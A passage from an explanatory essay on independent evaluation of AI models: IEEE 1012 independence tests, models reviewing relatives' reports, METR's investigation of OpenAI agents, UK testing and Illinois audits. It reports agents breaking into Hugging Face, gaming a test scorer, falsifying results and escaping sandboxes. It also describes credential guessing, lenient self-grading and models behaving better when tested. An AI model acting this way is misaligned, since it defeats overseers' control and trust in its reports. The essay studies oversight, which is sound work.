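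Having two people check "separately" should at least keep one person's verdict from influencing the other's, but it doesn't give them different evidence. If both compare the same blurred photograph with the same database picture, a close lookalike may fool both. Checking an identity document, or whether the person was in another city that day, would add more than looking at the photograph a third time.

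None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. Biometrics belongs to the first group, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under either heading, so the finance officer's company may never have to comply.

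One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. In 2023 the Commission had asked for standards for high-risk systems, including standards on human oversight. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Companies therefore still lack an official standard for effective oversight.

### Institutions that expect overseers to err

Green and Laux respond to the evidence on human error by looking beyond the individual reviewer. Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before the first decision, instead of on an official who has a minute for each case.

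Laux starts from democratic theory, where rules such as regular elections build in distrust of officials and so give people better grounds for trusting them. The article divides overseers into two kinds. First-degree overseers can change a decision before it takes effect, as the finance officer can. Second-degree overseers review and correct decisions afterwards, as an accountant might by examining last month's payments. Either kind can fail through incompetence or bad incentives. Even an officer who understands invoices well has a bad incentive if their bonus depends on paying quickly.

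Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. They are mainly for public institutions, but a company could adapt most of them. Officers could record their reason for each approval of a changed account, and the company could rotate them before routine makes them less attentive. It could require two people to approve large payments, bar officers who approve payments from editing the supplier file, and give suppliers a way to contest a refusal.

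These measures are plausible, but Laux offers them as design principles, not experimental results. Recording reasons, for example, can become as automatic as clicking "approve".

The second-degree overseer is probably the most useful addition for a company that doesn't know how good its officer is. The accountant could phone the suppliers behind a random sample of approved payments, which would uncover some that the officer should have stopped. Planted forgeries, like those used to test the auditors, would give an estimate of q, which the checkpoint formula leaves out. The accountant can't recover money that has already gone, but can report that the veto isn't working. But an accountant who works under the finance officer has a reason to find few mistakes.

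## Evaluators outside the developing organisation

AI developers have a similar problem when their own staff evaluate their models, and those staff increasingly use models to help. Older models may generate training text for a company's newest model, grade its tests, and review its safety report. If the older models were evaluated in the same way, the evaluations of all these models depend partly on one another, as the auditor's and monitor's logs do.

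### Models that review their relatives

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes several of these steps. The training data included text from other models, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, with extensive help from models. The older Mythos 5 then reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment chapter for misrepresentations and omissions, with access to many of the company's internal Slack channels.

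The review checked only whether the chapter matched Anthropic's internal discussions. It could reveal a concern that the draft had left out, but was much less likely to reveal one that nobody at the company had noticed.

These reviews do produce criticism. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally, reviewed the same chapter for Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), it called the chapter fair but found some summary points "milder" than the details beneath them. It also wrote that the authors had worked under time pressure and wanted more time to resolve some questions.

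The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review its August 2026 risk report. The 24-minute review began by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing a report on Claude models. It then made three criticisms: one section was more reassuring than the record supported, a mechanism for keeping evaluations out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but outsiders can't assess the last one without seeing the incident.

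A subtler problem is that a model may grade related models too generously. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. A company can withhold the writer's name, but that doesn't stop a judge from accepting mistakes it would have made itself, as the Qwen judge seemed to do.

A model could also corrupt the process deliberately. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists undermining safety research and poisoning the training data of future models among the possible routes to harm. These risks give the company a reason not to let one model family check itself, though listing them isn't evidence that any model has done these things.

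Outside testers also examine Anthropic's models, so the checking is not entirely internal. One tester found Fable 5.1 reading files outside the restricted environment where it was supposed to work, then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed.

### Three tests of independence

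The engineering standard that Ghanem applied to AI is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The US National Academies describe the independence it calls for as freedom to work without interference or restraint. The 2004 edition, IEEE (2004), divides this into three requirements:

- Technical independence: the verifiers did not help develop the product. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developer, they first test it for errors that could hide errors in the product.
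- Managerial independence: a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. It can report its findings without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence: the developer doesn't control the verifiers' budget, so it can't end an unwelcome inquiry by cutting off the money.

Mythos 5's review of the system card meets none of these requirements. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and supplied the computing power.

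An outside review can come much closer to independent verification. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of automating research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR still needed Anthropic's help to judge the argument, which relied heavily on unpublished evidence. Anthropic supplied the draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

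### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. The three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

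Their two main sources were a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI gave them a larger set that covered nearly every agent that had used the board.

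Wijk and colleagues could test how complete their set of transcripts was, because the same activity should appear in both the transcripts and the message board. They took 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test depends on the board being intact, but OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

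About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work, so that they could trick the scorer, rather than to steal answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also falsified commands or results. Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

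Many questions were outside the agreement:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether OpenAI's own report was accurate.

The investigators didn't see that report before publication. They also couldn't run new experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names another outside adviser, the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

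To read everything in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, for example, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

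The results are mixed on the standard's three tests. The investigators were not OpenAI staff and formed their own view of the evidence, but their main tool had been involved in the incident. They chose their methods, while OpenAI limited the period and could redact any non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They received no fee, which removes one financial pressure, but OpenAI controlled how much computing power they had. It raised the limit tenfold over the three visits, which made the larger analysis practical.

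### A government tester

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on developers for its budget. Developers have agreed to give it models to test before release, including an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

The institute can run a model itself, choose new tests and keep its own records, whereas METR's investigators at OpenAI had the records of a past event but couldn't question the main model. If the institute finds a problem before release, the developer can still fix it or delay the launch. But the developer decides when to hand over the model, and may change it after the test. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions of a model with and without training against harmful behaviour, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch.

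A test of Mythos 5 shows the advantage of separate records. The institute ran the model without its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and the institute reported this itself on 4 August 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later. The evidence therefore reached the public without passing through the developer. The case is also a reminder that an outside test can cause harm.

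### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

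To be independent under the law, an auditor must have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Auditors must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the developer must keep each unredacted audit report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

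These are strong rights of access, but the audit is narrow in scope. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor assesses the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The law requires each developer to write and follow its own framework for assessing catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company ran every test it had promised, even if those tests would miss a dangerous model. The payment auditor did much the same when it correctly found that the forged invoice conformed to company policy.

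The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee auditors. This might reduce the pressure, although developers would still hire the auditors.

| Evaluator | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
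|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, reviewing Anthropic's report | No; it comes from the same model family | No; Anthropic wrote its instructions | No |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Separate staff, but a model from the incident did much of the reading | They chose their methods; OpenAI set the period and could redact | No fee, but OpenAI supplied the computing power |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff and tests | It chooses its tests, once a developer provides a model | Yes; public money |
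| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The law requires outside expertise | The law sets the subject and gives access to records | The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result |

### Why companies still need internal evaluators

People inside a company can see problems as they emerge. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 throughout the later stages of training and found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials. The behaviour had spread to exercises outside the training set. Staff audited every exercise of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future training. An outside tester with only the finished model might have noticed the behaviour, but would have had trouble finding its cause.

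Internal evaluators can also detect rare behaviour because they can monitor ordinary work on a large scale. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, an outside evaluator who examined 10,000 similar outputs would expect to see less than one case.

Being inside the organisation doesn't guarantee an early warning, though. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Anthropic (2026) reports that its AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems missed a whole set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the outside review therefore improved the internal one before METR had read anything.

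Outside evaluators make mistakes too. The security company Gray Swan discovered that it had reported some tests for earlier Anthropic system cards as run without extended reasoning, although the models had been using it. A developer that can examine an evaluator's settings could help find such errors.

### What outside evaluators still depend on

An evaluator that has to use AI to read thousands of transcripts could choose a model from another developer. This would avoid using a model that took part in the incident, but models from different developers still share many errors. Whichever model it uses, the evaluator could add transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the model finds. This would be a version of the test that IEEE 1012 requires for shared tools, and it would also show whether the model describes the agents' misconduct as excusable.

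Models that detect signs of testing may behave better than in ordinary use, which can mislead outside evaluators as much as internal ones.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and this is the hardest dependence to remove. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgment while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter replied that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". That seems too strong, since the investigators published serious findings about OpenAI's agents and explained the limits of their work. But the commenter is right that OpenAI could decide whether to invite them back.

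The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Auditors conducting the Illinois audits will have a right to see a developer's records, but only to check its compliance. Private investigators who want to study the next incident as METR did will probably still need an invitation from the company whose models caused it.
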